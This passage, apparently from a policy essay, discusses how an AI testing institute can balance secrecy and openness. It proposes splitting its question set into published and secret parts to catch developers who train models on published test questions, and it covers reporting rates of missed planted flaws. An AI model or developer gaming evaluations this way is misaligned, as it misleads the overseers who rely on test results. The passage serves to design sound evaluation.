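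But if the institute keeps everything secret, other testers can't find mistakes in its methods or avoid needlessly repeating its work. An institute with 200 questions could publish 50 and keep 150 secret. If the two sets were equally difficult and a model did much better on the published one, that would suggest its developer had trained it on those questions. The institute could also publish old tests once it had replaced them. Publishing how often it finds planted flaws would reveal even less, since a company can learn that the institute misses 30% of them without seeing any questions.

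An institute may not want to publish how many planted flaws it missed. It depends on ministers for its budget and on developers for access, and they won't like reading that three in ten got through. It also shouldn't plant the flaws itself, because it could make them easy to find. A university or a third-party evaluator could plant them instead, and would have to build its own skills to do it well.
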